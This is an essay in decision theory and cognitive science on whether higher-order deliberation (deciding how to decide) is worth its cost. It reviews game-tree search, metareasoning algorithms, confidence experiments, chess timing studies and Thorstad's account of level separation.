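Deeper search rarely makes chess programs play worse, because neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead after most of her moves, so one misjudged position is less likely to mislead the program about the whole line. Nau tested this explanation in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982). He compared games in which the final results were independent of each other with games in which the result built up gradually from the moves. Deeper search led to worse play in the first kind of game and better play in the second.

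The example also assumes that the program evaluates distant positions no more accurately than near ones. If its evaluations become more accurate towards the end of the game, or if it can search all the way to the end, the extra depth may be worthwhile.

For an agent in a pathological game, the value of computation is negative even if thinking takes no time or resources. This is a stronger result than diminishing returns, but Nau's trees consist of moves in a game, and all the extra thinking stays at one level. Errors could build up in a similar way for someone who relies on rough judgements about methods, then on rough judgements about those judgements. That would depend on how closely the errors are related, and the experiments on game trees can't show whether it happens.

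### Programs that choose what to compute

A program that always searches to the same depth cannot adjust how much it deliberates. Callaway and colleagues mention an estimate that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second while Kasparov examined three. Since Kasparov played nearly as well, he must have chosen very carefully which positions to examine.

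Russell and Wefald tried to give programs some of this ability around 1990. Their program for the board game Othello estimated the value of each possible search step and took the most valuable one next. They based each estimate on the assumption that the search would end after that step, as in the one-step rule from the sampling example. They knew this assumption was false in general, but the program still soundly beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

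In 2018 Callaway and colleagues found a way for a program to look beyond the next step without calculating everything that might follow. For each computation it could run, the program calculates the two limits from the sampling example, which are the value of acting immediately afterwards and the value of perfect information. It also calculates how much it would help to know everything relevant to that computation. The computation's score is a weighted average of these three values, minus a multiple of its cost to allow for the cost of later steps. The program runs the computation with the highest score, or stops if no score is positive. It learns the weights beforehand by trying different ones on thousands of simulated decisions.

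The program was tested on three tasks that penalized each computation. In the first, it had to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price would rise or fall, and could examine up to 29 pieces of evidence before answering, with a penalty for each. The learned rule came within about 5% of the best possible result at every penalty tested, and on average did 20% better than the one-step rule.

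In the second task, the program chose one of two to five options with unknown chances of success. Each computation simulated one option once. The results, after subtracting the cost of the simulations, were as follows:

| Way of choosing simulations | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Run as many as possible | 0.20 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| Learned rule | 0.6535 |
| Best possible | 0.6596 |

Callaway and colleagues report that the learned rule achieved 99.1% of the best possible result. This figure makes the rule look slightly better than it was, because picking an option at random, without any simulations, would already score 0.50. The learned rule captured about 96% of the possible improvement over this baseline, and the one-step rule about 63%. Running as many simulations as possible was much worse than running none.

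The third task was planning a route through a branching tree, where each stop added or subtracted one point and the program could spend points to find out which. On small trees, the learned rule got 98.4% of the best possible result. Across all the trees and point deductions, it averaged 0.392 points per step of the route, compared with 0.307 for the one-step rule. A program that uncovered everything lost 1.74 points per step, while setting off without looking would have averaged zero.

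The second task gives a rough idea of what different levels are worth. Picking an option belongs to D0, running simulations first to D1, using a rule to work out which simulation to run next to D2, and choosing between such rules to D3. An agent that always ran as many simulations as possible would gain 0.40 by switching to the one-step rule, and at most another 0.06 by then looking for a better rule. This fits Thorstad's claim that the benefits soon diminish, though much of the first gain comes from abandoning a very poor strategy. An agent that started by not thinking at all would gain 0.10 from the one-step rule and then up to 0.06 from a better one, so its gains would diminish much less sharply.

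### Charging for the choice of computations

In those three tasks, the program was penalized for running simulations but not for the effort of choosing them. Callaway and colleagues added a penalty for that effort in a fourth test. An emergency manager has 24 hours before a tornado arrives to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado badly damages. Her one supercomputer can simulate the tornado's effect on one city at a time. A simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, depending on the version of the test.

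Before any simulations, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage. The expected cost of leaving a city alone is therefore 2, so without further information she should evacuate every city, at a total cost of 10 or 30. Simulations help her find the cities she can safely leave alone.

Callaway and colleagues compared their learned rule with the simplest alternative, dividing the simulations evenly between the cities. The even division took no time to work out. The learned rule took about one thousandth of a second per choice with 10 cities and three thousandths with 30, but to be cautious, they counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds. Even so, using the rule meant running at most one fewer simulation. If each simulation takes 15 minutes, for example, the manager can run 95 instead of 96.

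The learned rule still did better after this deduction, for all the simulation times they considered. They plotted the benefit but gave no figure for it, and they report that it was greater with 30 cities than with 10 and greatest when simulations took an intermediate amount of time. This is because she can run only a few simulations when they are very long, however well she chooses them, while she can learn a lot from very short ones even if she divides them evenly.

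This is direct evidence that deliberation at D2 can be worth the time it takes, but the conditions were favourable because choosing a simulation took almost no time compared with running one. In follow-up tests with a heavier charge, the rule remained useful only when running a simulation took substantially longer than choosing it. A person deciding whether to consult a spreadsheet or an adviser may not have that advantage, since thinking about the choice can take her nearly as long as using the spreadsheet.

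The penalty also left out the time spent learning the weights. Callaway and colleagues justify this by imagining a manager who learns them once and uses them in many emergencies. They did reuse one set of weights, learned for 20 cities and 50 simulations, in both versions of the test. For a single tornado, the time spent on training might well have outweighed the benefit.

Researchers have since applied the value of computation to language models, which can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths trained models with a reward that rose when the written reasoning made the right answer more likely and fell as the reasoning got longer. The trained models performed about as well as models using standard step-by-step methods and produced 20% to 37% less text. Much of the other methods' reasoning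 was therefore unnecessary for the test questions. The percentages are mostly of historical interest now because they come from 2024 models. Here too, the reward accounted for the length of the reasoning but not for the training that taught the models when to reason.

None of these programs deliberated above D2 while making a decision. The training came closest, because it searched among ways of choosing computations, which is a kind of D3. But it happened in advance, the researchers set it up, and they never counted the computation it used against the benefit. The experiments therefore can't show whether a program that did D3 itself would gain anything once that computation was counted, and they have even less bearing on D4.

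### Players who think about other players

Some simulations go beyond a second level, but their levels are those of game theory, in which players reason about each other's reasoning. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated such players in four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors, in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (2013).

Suppose Ann has been playing paper a lot. Ben notices this and plays scissors. He is using zero-order reasoning, since he looks only at what she does and not at what she thinks. With first-order reasoning, Ann predicts his scissors and plays rock. With second-order reasoning, Ben predicts her rock and plays paper. With third-order reasoning, Ann predicts his paper and plays scissors.

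De Weerd and colleagues found that first-order players clearly beat zero-order players, as second-order players did first-order ones. Third-order players had only a limited further advantage. This looks very much like the pattern Thorstad expects, with two worthwhile levels and little to gain after that.

However, the gain from an extra level of reasoning in these games depends on how far the opponent has gone. Ann's third-order reasoning helps her if Ben is using second-order reasoning. If he is only reacting to her habit of playing paper, he will play scissors, and her scissors will draw when rock would have won. A player who can't tell how far her opponent has gone may therefore do better with fewer levels. A saver who is choosing between a spreadsheet and an adviser has no opponent of this kind. D3 is worth something to her only if her usual way of choosing a method is poor and she can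 find a better one without too much time or effort.

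## Experiments and field records of people deciding

A programmer can set how long a program runs and measure how much the extra computation improves its decisions. An experimenter can't make a person think exactly three steps ahead, or directly measure how much effort the third step took. Most human studies therefore measure something related, such as what people pay for information, how sure they feel or how long they take, and infer the rest from a model.

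Economists tend to measure the cost of thinking in money, for instance by asking what a person would pay to avoid a laborious task. Cognitive scientists more often use response time, since more processing takes longer. Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025), in *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, review both approaches and warn that people who avoid a hard task may be avoiding mistakes more than effort. They add that working out which strategy to use has its own cost, which research on learned costs has "largely overlooked". So there seems to be no established measure of what it costs a person to go from D1 to D2, or to any higher level.

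### When to stop comparing two job offers

Someone with two detailed job offers can't see at once which is better, but she can learn more by thinking about pensions, leave, health plans and so on. Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, treat her estimate of the difference between the offers as a number that moves up and down at random while she thinks. Thinking longer (depth within a level) uses up her time, and at some point she stops and takes the offer that looks better.

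Suppose (the figures are invented) that the offers look equal at first, and that a minute's thought typically shifts her estimate of the difference by $10 and costs her $1. If she stops as soon as one offer is A dollars ahead, she ends up on average with A/2 more than a random pick would have given her, and it takes her A²/100 minutes to get there. Her net gain is

A/2 − A²/100

This is highest when A is 25. She then thinks for 6.25 minutes on average and comes out $6.25 ahead.

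Gabaix and Laibson doubt that people find this stopping point. Under their alternative, called directed cognition, she keeps thinking as long as some further stretch of thought would be worth its cost, assuming she had to choose at the end of it. Because the stretch can be of any length, this rule would show that the second and third samples in the sampling example are worth drawing together, which the one-step rule missed. But it ignores her option to stop sooner or go on longer depending on what she learns. She therefore undervalues thinking and stops when one offer is about $10 ahead. That takes about one minute and gains her $4.04, nearly two thirds of the maximum gain in a sixth of the time.

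The optimal plan is easy to find in this example only because the problem is simple. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a student who has to choose among 13 dormitories and 4 apartments, each with 8 features. She has 136 things to estimate, and a full plan must also allow for how uncertain each estimate is and how news about one bears on the others. That comes to 9,452 quantities, any of which might change as she thinks. Standard methods usually can't solve problems of this size. Even if someone could solve one, Gabaix and Laibson worry that the solution wouldn't describe how real people decide.

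They also concede in a footnote that their model may be inconsistent, because it counts the time the optimal agent spends on the offers but not the effort of working out her stopping rule. They suggest that she may have learned the rule from experience. This is the regress objection again, and it also applies to directed cognition, which leaves out the effort of working out its own rule, although that effort is much smaller.

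Gabaix and Laibson then had undergraduates solve one-player games in the form of large decision trees. Directed cognition explained the students' choices better than a model of a rational agent for whom thinking has no cost. This is a weak test, because hardly anyone would expect a student to examine a large tree completely. The researchers could calculate the fully rational model only by setting the cost of thinking to zero. The result supports the idea that thinking has a cost, but it can't show whether the students stopped too early.

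A later paper by the same two economists with Guillermo Moloche and Stephen Weinberg, *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), comes closer to that question. In one experiment information cost money, and in the other it used up scarce time. Where directed cognition and the fully rational model made clearly different predictions, directed cognition matched the participants' behaviour better. People's stopping rules may therefore earn them less than the best rule would, but in the job example the loss is at most $2.21. A person with only one such choice to make would be better off not looking for a better rule if finding it took more than about two minutes.

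### What it costs to treat each case differently

A doctor who fits the treatment to each patient gets better results than one who gives nearly everyone the same treatment, but has to think more. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) measures in bits how much a decision policy depends on the particular case. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

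In the first experiment, 97 people saw one of four images at a time and pressed one of four keys. Each image had a best key, which won 75% of the time, while the others won 25%. Always pressing the same key would use zero bits and win on 37.5% of trials, while always pressing the best key for each image would use two bits and win on 75%.

Blocks lasted about three minutes, and the pause between trials was zero, half a second or two seconds. As in Vul and colleagues' model, careful responses delay later decisions, so a person who wants the most reward per minute should discriminate less when the pause is short. A second experiment, with 99 people, varied the number of images from two to six. Two more experiments tested heavier loads and different sizes of reward.

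Liu and colleagues found that a mental cost rising with the square of the number of bits could describe how people adjusted their policies across the four experiments. On this account, the second bit adds three times as much as the first. Many earlier models had assumed for convenience that each bit adds the same amount.

This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a steeply rising cost of thinking in people. The result deserves some caution because the researchers chose the cost models after seeing the data, although they registered their tests of behaviour in advance. The curve also can't be extended from bits to levels of thinking, because all the bits belong to one level. A person who uses two bits is distinguishing more images, not thinking about how to think about them.

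### Learning which strategy suits which problem

Thorstad cites Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017) where he introduces D2. In their model, a person learns from experience to predict how well each of her strategies will work on a given kind of problem and how much time and effort it will take, then picks the one with the best balance of the two. The model accounts for older findings in areas from arithmetic to decision-making, and four new experiments supported its distinctive predictions. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people gradually learn to make better use of imperfect heuristics.

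An invented example shows why learning matters so much here. A shopper often has to choose between two phones. The right choice is worth $20 to her, and a minute of her time is worth $1. Comparing every feature takes five minutes and gets the right phone 90% of the time, for an average net gain of $13. Comparing only the cameras takes half a minute. If the phones differ mainly in their cameras, this gets the right phone 85% of the time, for an average net gain of $16.50. Otherwise, it gets the right phone only 60% of the time, and the average net gain falls to $11.50.

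If both kinds of choice are equally common, always going by the camera nets her $14 on average. Matching the strategy to the phones nets $14.75, a gain of 75 cents, but if choosing the strategy takes her longer than 45 seconds, she does worse than if she had always gone by the camera. Once she has practised enough to recognise the two kinds of choice at a glance, she can keep nearly all of the 75 cents.

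Most of the cost of D2 was then incurred earlier, as it was for Callaway and colleagues' trained program. Thorstad's saver gets too little practice to benefit much, and she may never even compare strategies. Schulze and colleagues describe an "entry cost" that keeps people from engaging at all with a decision that looks too daunting, and one of their examples is investing in the stock market.

Experiments on learned strategy choice therefore support the claim that having an answer at D2 is valuable. They don't show whether deliberating about D2 before each decision is worthwhile, which is closer to what Thorstad's cost claim is about.

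### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many intelligent people say 10 cents when asked. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

The usual explanation is that people replace "costs $1.00 more" with "costs $1.00", which turns the puzzle into a subtraction. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick suggested in 2002 that people then don't check whether the quick method might be unreliable. In the terms used here, the quick method and the explicit calculation are procedures in D1, and deciding whether to trust the quick one is part of D2.

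Thorstad reviews later evidence that people do sense some problem with the quick answer. Researchers gave participants the tricky problems and similar ones in which the quick answer is correct (the bat costs $1.00, for instance). Participants took longer over the tricky versions and felt less sure of their answers, and eye-tracking and thinking aloud also showed signs of conflict. They also tend to stop making the mistake when the numbers in the puzzle are less tempting. Differences between people fit three factors that ought to matter: how well they monitor themselves, how well they can do the calculation, and how strong a doubt has to be before they act on it.

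Thorstad argues that even people who notice the risk can't sensibly override every quick answer, because calculation takes effort. Suppose a mistake costs someone $1 and working the answer out costs 25 cents. She should work it out only if she thinks the quick answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. She should accept answers that feel only slightly doubtful, say with a 10% chance of error, and some of those will be wrong, perhaps including the quick answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

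This defence is plausible, but it depends on what a check costs. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a couple of seconds. If that is worth 2 cents to her, she should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%, and people who feel even a faint doubt are letting through too much. The studies Thorstad cites show that people register the conflict. They would also have to measure the cost of checking and the strength of the doubt to show that ignoring it was reasonable. (Psychologists also disagree about the order in which the quick and the careful reasoning happen.)

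Whoever is right about that, the bat-and-ball problem is hard to reconcile with the idea that effort rises rapidly from level to level. The doubt arises while the person is answering and takes a moment at most, whereas the calculation it could trigger takes real work. D2 therefore takes less effort than D1 here, at least if having a doubt counts as solving D2. Finding the best policy for when to doubt oneself would be harder.

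### Confidence in one's confidence

Very few experiments study levels of reflection above doubting an answer. The closest to a direct test is *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition* (Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2022), in which people judged their own judgements up to the fourth order.

People first judged which of two striped patches had the wider stripes (the first-order task). The researchers adjusted the difference in width for each person, and on average people got 78% right. After each judgment, they rated their confidence in it as high or low (second order). After every two trials, they chose the trial on which their confidence rating had been more fitting (third order), then rated their confidence in that choice as high or low.

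The third question is easy to misread as "Which answer are you more sure of?" Suppose she was guessing on the first trial and said "low", then barely chose "high" on the second. She should pick the first trial, because "low" was clearly the right rating there. Participants seem to have understood this, since they preferred a low rating to a high one on about a third of trials.

Twelve practised observers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, did 800 trials each. Their judgements were informative at every order. High-confidence answers were correct more often than low-confidence ones. This difference was greater on the trials they chose at the third order, and greater still when they were confident of that choice. A statistical model that included the fourth-order ratings fitted the data significantly better than one without them.

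Recht and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with each order by comparing each person with an ideal observer who sees the patches equally badly but makes perfect use of what she sees. Most people were close to this ideal in their first confidence ratings. On average, they were further from it at the third and fourth orders, though the decline was uneven, and some people were closer to the ideal at a higher order than at a lower one.

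With each higher order, even a perfect judge's ratings become less informative about the order below. Recht and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a perfect judge from someone answering at random could take 8,000 trials at the fifth order to reach the precision achieved at the third. They conclude that judgements beyond the fourth order are unlikely to be usable in the real world, and that usefulness inevitably falls as the order rises.

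This supports the second half of Thorstad's claim better than any other study of people, but some of the drop at the third order may be due to the kind of question rather than its order. The second- and fourth-order questions required a rating, while the third-order question required comparing two trials, which puts more strain on memory. Ten of the participants returned for a version that put the comparison at the second order and the rating at the third. Their errors matched the kind of question more closely than its order.

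It is also uncertain how the errors build up. Recht and colleagues prefer a model in which some errors carry over to the next judgement and others affect only the current answer. But its advantage over a model with a single source of error was small, and the simpler model does slightly better on one of the standard scores they report.

Answering the extra questions didn't noticeably harm people's second-order judgements, but the experiment didn't measure how much time or effort the questions took, so it provides little evidence about the cost of deliberation. The observers assessed their own thinking but didn't use those judgements to change how they looked at the next patch, whereas in D2 and D3 an agent has to choose a way of thinking.

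### Is the third order a separate step?

Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, suspect that people may answer third-order questions by a shortcut. Their participants decided which of two groups of dots was larger, as if sitting an exam, and predicted their grade from A to D. After each pair of exams, they picked the one on which the prediction fitted better. Thirty people did 250 pairs each. (The researchers loosened a rule for excluding people whose accuracy was unusually high or low, because the original rule would have removed over half of the participants.)

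People were 8 percentage points more accurate and 11 points more confident on the exams they picked. Their confidence also tracked accuracy slightly better on those exams by one measure, but not by the standard one, which adjusts for how well people do the basic task. The small advantage disappeared when Sherman and Seth looked only at pairs with equal predictions, or left out the extreme grades, so people may just have picked exams on which they had predicted an A or a D.

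But this shortcut is close to what an ideal observer does. In Recht and colleagues' model, the ideal observer picks the trial on which her impression was furthest from the line between high and low confidence, and extreme grades are a good sign of that distance. If people can come close to the ideal with a simple habit, third-order judgments may take them very little effort.

*Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition* (Zheng, Recht and Rahnev, 2023) provides direct evidence for this. Thirty-six people recruited online judged which of two squares held more dots, when one held 100 and the other 85. In one condition, they rated their confidence as high or low and then said how certain they were of that rating. In the other, they gave a single confidence rating from 1 to 4. Each pair of answers in the first condition corresponds to one number in the second, so "high" and "certain"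 is a 4, and "low" and "certain" is a 1.

The two conditions gave almost identical results. On a scale where 1 means as good as the person's eyesight allows, confidence ratings scored 0.96 when people were certain of them and 0.46 when they weren't. Converting the four-point ratings gave 0.98 and 0.45. The third-order question introduced no detectable errors.

This could mean that the third level takes almost no extra effort. It could equally mean that the third level isn't new and people were just reporting their confidence more finely in two steps. Zheng and colleagues checked whether people had picked up the four-point scale from doing that condition first, and found that the order made no important difference. They still can't rule out the second reading, and they limit their conclusion to judgements about what people see.

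If a third-order judgement is a finer reading of the same evidence, one can calculate its value. Suppose an ideal observer gets 78% of her answers right. She gives high confidence to the clearer half of all her answers, and is certain of the half of her confidence ratings that lie furthest from the line between high and low confidence.

| Her rating | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High, certain | 28% | 95% |
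| High, uncertain | 22% | 85% |
| Low, uncertain | 28% | 72% |
| Low, certain | 22% | 57% |

Suppose that a wrong answer costs her $1 and that for 30 cents she can take a second look, which always reveals the right answer. If she has no sense of confidence, she should never look again, and she loses 22 cents per answer on average. If she looks again whenever her confidence is low, her average loss falls to 19.8 cents. If she looks again only when she is certain that her confidence is low, it falls to 19.2 cents. Even a perfect reading of her evidence couldn't bring it below 18.9 cents. The second order therefore saves her 2.2 cents, the third saves another 0.6, and all higher orders together can save at most 0.3.

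Thorstad describes this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed. If a second look costs 40 cents, low confidence alone doesn't justify it, because she is wrong on only 34% of her low-confidence answers. At that price, the second order is worth nothing and the third saves her 0.6 cents.

A third-order judgement can be worth much more if it draws on something new. Recht and colleagues mention that a person may have low confidence because she has too little information or because the information she gets is unreliable. More looking helps only in the first case. A saver would likewise benefit from knowing whether she is unsure about her plan because she hasn't read the figures or because nobody can predict the markets.

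Repeating a judgement can help even if people don't move to a higher-order one. *Think twice* (Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto, 2023) reports that people in two online experiments improved their confidence ratings when asked to reconsider their first one. An experiment on higher-order judgements therefore ideally needs a comparison group who spend as long reconsidering the lower-order judgement.

### Steps of reasoning about an opponent

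People also seem to stop early in games. *The Flatland Fallacy*, reviewing earlier work on strategic reasoning, reports that people can rarely think more than two steps ahead of others. These steps are different from levels like D1 and D2, but they raise the question of whether people stop because they can't go further or because it isn't worth it.

In one game, two players each name an amount from $11 to $20 and receive it. A player who names exactly one dollar less than the other gets a bonus of $20. Someone who doesn't think about her opponent names 20. Someone who expects her opponent to name 20 names 19, and wins $39 if she is right. Another step of this reasoning leads to 18, the next to 17, and so on. If the bonus rises to $80, each step could gain her more, so a player who weighs the possible gain against the effort of thinking should be willing to think further.

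Penta and Alaoui (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, predict this from a model in which the costs of reasoning reflect a player's abilities and the benefits come from the payoffs. (They later stated a theorem giving the conditions under which reasoning can be described this way.) They also distinguish how far a player has reasoned from what she does. In the example, a player who has thought through four steps should still name 19 if she believes her opponent will name 20. Naming 16, the number her four steps lead to, would earn her $23 less.

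An experimenter who looked only at the numbers people chose would often underestimate how far they had thought. To separate people's choices from their depth of thought, Penta and Alaoui varied what players believed about the payoffs, their opponents, and their opponents' beliefs. They report that the results strongly support their model and that existing models of reasoning in games don't explain them.

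When people stop after two steps of reasoning, they may do so partly because the stakes are small or they have a low opinion of their opponent, and not necessarily because they have reached a fixed mental limit. This fits the idea that people stop when further steps aren't worth the effort. It also means we can't assume that people would stop at the same point in an important decision as they usually do in a low-stakes experiment.

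### What chess clocks record

Laboratory tasks are short, artificial and low-stakes. Chess players make hard decisions that matter to them, and a clock records how long each one takes. Programs much stronger than any human can then assess the moves.

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2022), Evan Russek and colleagues took records of millions of online games and used a chess program to estimate how much planning would improve the choice of move in each position. Players spent more time where planning was more beneficial, and stronger players did this more. People therefore seem to have some sense of when thinking is worthwhile before they do it, as they would if they had a working answer to D2.

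The estimate of the benefit comes from a program, however, and deep search may help a program in positions where it would not help a person. The finding also concerns only how players divide their time between moves. A player could spend more time on the moves where thinking helps more and still think too long, or too briefly, about every move.

In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter also used a chess program to judge professional players' moves. They found that faster decisions went with better moves. At first sight, this suggests that long thought is useless or even harmful, as in Nau's pathological games.

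That conclusion would be a mistake, as the sampling example shows. The agent in that example draws samples until one answer is two ahead. Suppose she faces easy and hard problems equally often and can't tell which is which. Each sample is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 60% of the time on hard ones. She stops after two samples if they agree, and these quick answers are right 87% of the time. If they disagree, she keeps sampling, and these slower answers are right only 77% of the time.

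Her slow answers are less accurate because her samples disagree more often on hard problems, so more of her slow answers are to hard problems. When her first two samples disagreed, the extra thinking raised her accuracy from the 50% she would have achieved by guessing to 77%. Sunde and colleagues consider their finding consistent with models of this kind, in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough.

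Comparing only positions that a program rates as equally difficult doesn't help much, because they may not be equally difficult for the player. Someone who has studied the opening may quickly find a good move in a position where someone who hasn't thinks for a long time and plays a bad one. A player also tends to think longer when she has just noticed that something is wrong.

Clock times don't support the opposite inference either. If players think longest where thinking helps most, their long thoughts may have helped a great deal on average, but the last minute of each could still have been wasted. The value of computation depends on what that last minute adds. To measure it, someone would have to interrupt players at random moments, record the move they would have made, and compare it with the move they make when allowed to continue.

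## Which decision problems a bounded agent faces

If the evidence had fully supported Thorstad, with costs rising steeply from level to level and benefits vanishing after D2, it would have shown that a saver should not deliberate at D3. But she might still face D3, just as Savage's bettor still has to pick a digit of π when computing it isn't worth the cost.

Thorstad doesn't explain why an agent wouldn't face a problem just because it isn't worth solving. He mentions cost as one reason bounded agents typically don't work with rich descriptions of their problems, full of facts about their own thinking. But he clarifies in a note that his series need not match how agents describe their problems to themselves, so this point about cost doesn't settle which problems they face. He also concludes, fairly cautiously, that the connection with bounded agents' problems becomes less and less plausible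 as the series continues beyond every finite level into the transfinite, which could be true of Dω but not of D3.

### Three tests for facing a problem

Invented figures for the retirement example illustrate the gap. The saver's payslips and pension statements contain enough information to show that $6,000 is the best amount to save this year. Compared with saving nothing, saving $6,000 is worth $900 to her and saving $4,000 is worth $800. She could work out the best amount in an evening with a spreadsheet, which would take $150 worth of her time, or repeat last year's $4,000, which would take none. Comparing these two methods would take $20 worth of time and lead her to repeat last year's amount. In fact, she glances at a few amounts, doesn't think about methods, and saves $4,000 again.

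Thorstad rejects one way to fill the gap, a test on which an agent faces only the problems she represents to herself. On this test, the saver faces only D0. He seems right to reject it, because it would let her get rid of a problem by not thinking about it. If the spreadsheet had cost her only $10, she would have lost $90 by not considering it, and the natural criticism is that she overlooked an option. The test rules out that criticism, because she can't overlook an option in a problem she doesn't face. It makes more sense for predicting what people do, because they can't be tempted by an option they never think of. Lipman, who is interested in prediction, argues that a model of limited rationality has to get the agent's perceptions right.

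A second test would close the gap by counting an agent as facing only the problems that repay solving. But finding the best amount to save costs the saver $150 and gains her $100, so by this test she doesn't face even D0, although she has to save some amount or none. A defender could count repeating last year's amount as a free solution to D0, but then doing nothing should count as a free solution to D12, and the test excludes nothing.

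The second test also makes the problems a person faces depend on her habits. The agent in the sampling example would gain $2.40 from thinking about how many samples to draw if she normally draws one, and $19.40 if she normally draws fifteen. If the thought costs $3, the test implies that she faces the question only if she has the worse habit of drawing fifteen, even though her options are the same either way. And the test rules out the sensible advice to leave a problem alone because it isn't worth the trouble. Thorstad wants to give this advice about twelfth-order deliberation, as the right answer to a problem that an agent may really face.

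His own test is whether the agent has options at that level "in our capacity as rational agents". He says that on many views, people pass this test only for the first few levels. They may be unable to act on higher-order considerations, or their responses to them may be too automatic to count as something they do. He adds that some Bayesians may think people face every problem in an infinite series, and he doesn't rule that out.

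The phrase about rational agents matters because anyone can carry out a twelfth-order procedure of a sort. The saver could toss a coin to decide how to decide how to decide, and so on through twelve tosses, until the last toss determined whether she opened the spreadsheet. Her toss at level 12 would select an eleventh-order procedure, but not in response to any reason for preferring it to another.

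How far this ability extends is a question for psychology, and the limit isn't obviously D2. In experiments, people's judgements of their own confidence stayed informative up to the fourth order, although nobody had to choose a way of thinking. *Ties* (Weatherson 2024) discusses an everyday case, the economist Miles Kimball's suggestion that a person might spend one afternoon working out how much time to spend comparing products on each of her many future shopping trips. Spending the afternoon that way is an option in D2. Weatherson replies that there are better things to do with a Saturday afternoon, which is a judgement at D3, made for a good reason and with hardly any effort. One can also ask how much thought to give to whether to spend the afternoon that way, but most people would struggle to name two different ways of going about it.

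The test is harder to apply to quick, automatic responses. Thorstad mentions an increasingly popular view that people solve D2 largely by attending to feelings their thinking produces, such as a sense of error, rather than by forming beliefs about how they think. He takes this to show that D2 is within reach of bounded agents, perhaps even some animals. But these feelings also arise automatically. If acting on a vague unease counts as rational agency at D2, he needs a reason why an equally automatic adjustment at D3 would not. Perhaps the difference is that a person can notice the unease and choose whether to act on it, but has no such choice about a process she never notices.

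The cost of deliberation can still affect which decision problems an agent faces, because a high enough cost makes deliberation impossible. Nobody can make a comparison that would take 300,000 years, for example. Rising costs might remove one option after another from the higher levels until only doing nothing remained, and an agent with only one option has no decision to make. This is probably the best repair for the argument, but it needs a much stronger premise than that high-level thinking isn't worth the effort. Every method at that level would have to be impossible for the agent, including rough methods, which can be quick.

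### Judging each level separately

Thorstad doesn't try to pick out the one problem that a bounded agent really faces. She faces several at once, such as how to act, how to decide how to act, and how to choose a way of deciding. He calls his account of how to judge her answers "level separation". It makes three claims:

1. An option at any level is rational if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every other option at that level. The verdict doesn't depend on how the agent did at other levels.
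2. The standard is the best available option, not a good enough one.
3. In most contexts, theorists should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they end up doing.

The first claim requires separate comparisons for the saver. Among amounts, saving $6,000 is worth $900 and saving $4,000 is worth $800, so saving $4,000 was irrational. Among methods, repeating last year's amount nets $800 and using the spreadsheet nets $750, so her method was rational. Comparing the methods first would have left her with $780, so she was also right to skip that comparison. The verdict on the amount differs because the time a method takes reduces the value of the method but not the value of saving $6,000.

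Thorstad thinks that neither Lipman's limit problem nor Mongin's convergence between levels is necessary. Each problem the agent faces is well-posed by itself, so each of these verdicts can be reached without the others. The agent needs no joint solution or equilibrium, and it doesn't matter if the levels disagree.

This neatly avoids the regress, but the resulting advice is odd. To meet the standard for amounts as well as the one for methods, she would have to save $6,000 without doing the work that shows $6,000 to be best, which she could do only by luck. Thorstad can reply that these are standards for judging what she does, not instructions for her to follow, and he says in a note that calculating expected utilities is often a poor way to maximise them. The reply is fair, but it means that she can use level separation only to judge afterwards what she got right and wrong, not to decide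 what to do next.

A more serious difficulty is what "expected utility" means for someone who hasn't done the calculation. Judging her choice of $4,000 irrational takes into account everything that follows from the papers in her drawer. On Hacking's weaker theory, only what she has already worked out counts, and before she opens the spreadsheet she may have no reason to think $6,000 better than $4,000. In that case, choosing $4,000 was as rational as the method she used to choose it. Thorstad says that he judges decision procedures and their results *ex ante*, without hindsight, but this doesn't settle whether to count conclusions that she could have drawn and didn't. If they don't count, many apparent cases of rational thinking leading to irrational action disappear, which removes one of the main reasons for distinguishing the levels.

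The second claim may also be too strict. Thorstad developed his account of rational thinking for bounded agents in a later book, *Inquiry under bounds* (2024). In a response collected under Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Z Quanbeck argues that the book's demanding standard undermines its attempt to show that apparently biased thinking is often rational. The saver shows how this could happen. Suppose that ten minutes of rough calculation, worth $10 of her time, would have led her to an amount worth $880. That method nets $870, so repeating last year's amount was not the best method, and she was irrational at D1 too. Few people use the best method open to them. Thorstad could use a softer version, on which rationality comes in degrees and an option can be highly rational without being the best. That would help her if she had lost $5 by repeating last year's amount, but perhaps not if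 she had lost $70.

### Actions that inherit their rationality from the method

Herbert Simon and most of his successors would approve of the $4,000. Simon wrote in 1976 that behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Thorstad calls this approach the way of indirection, because it judges an action only by the deliberation that led to it. Some theorists extend it upwards, so that a method is rational if it results from a rational choice of methods, and so on to the top of the series. In Lipman's limit problem, for example, the best option overall would determine whether everything below it is rational.

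Thorstad objects that the indirect view requires the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. His example is a person who makes a small bet that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents. Her decision not to check may have been sensible, but her reasoning and her bet were poor. Anyone who holds the indirect view has to approve of all three.

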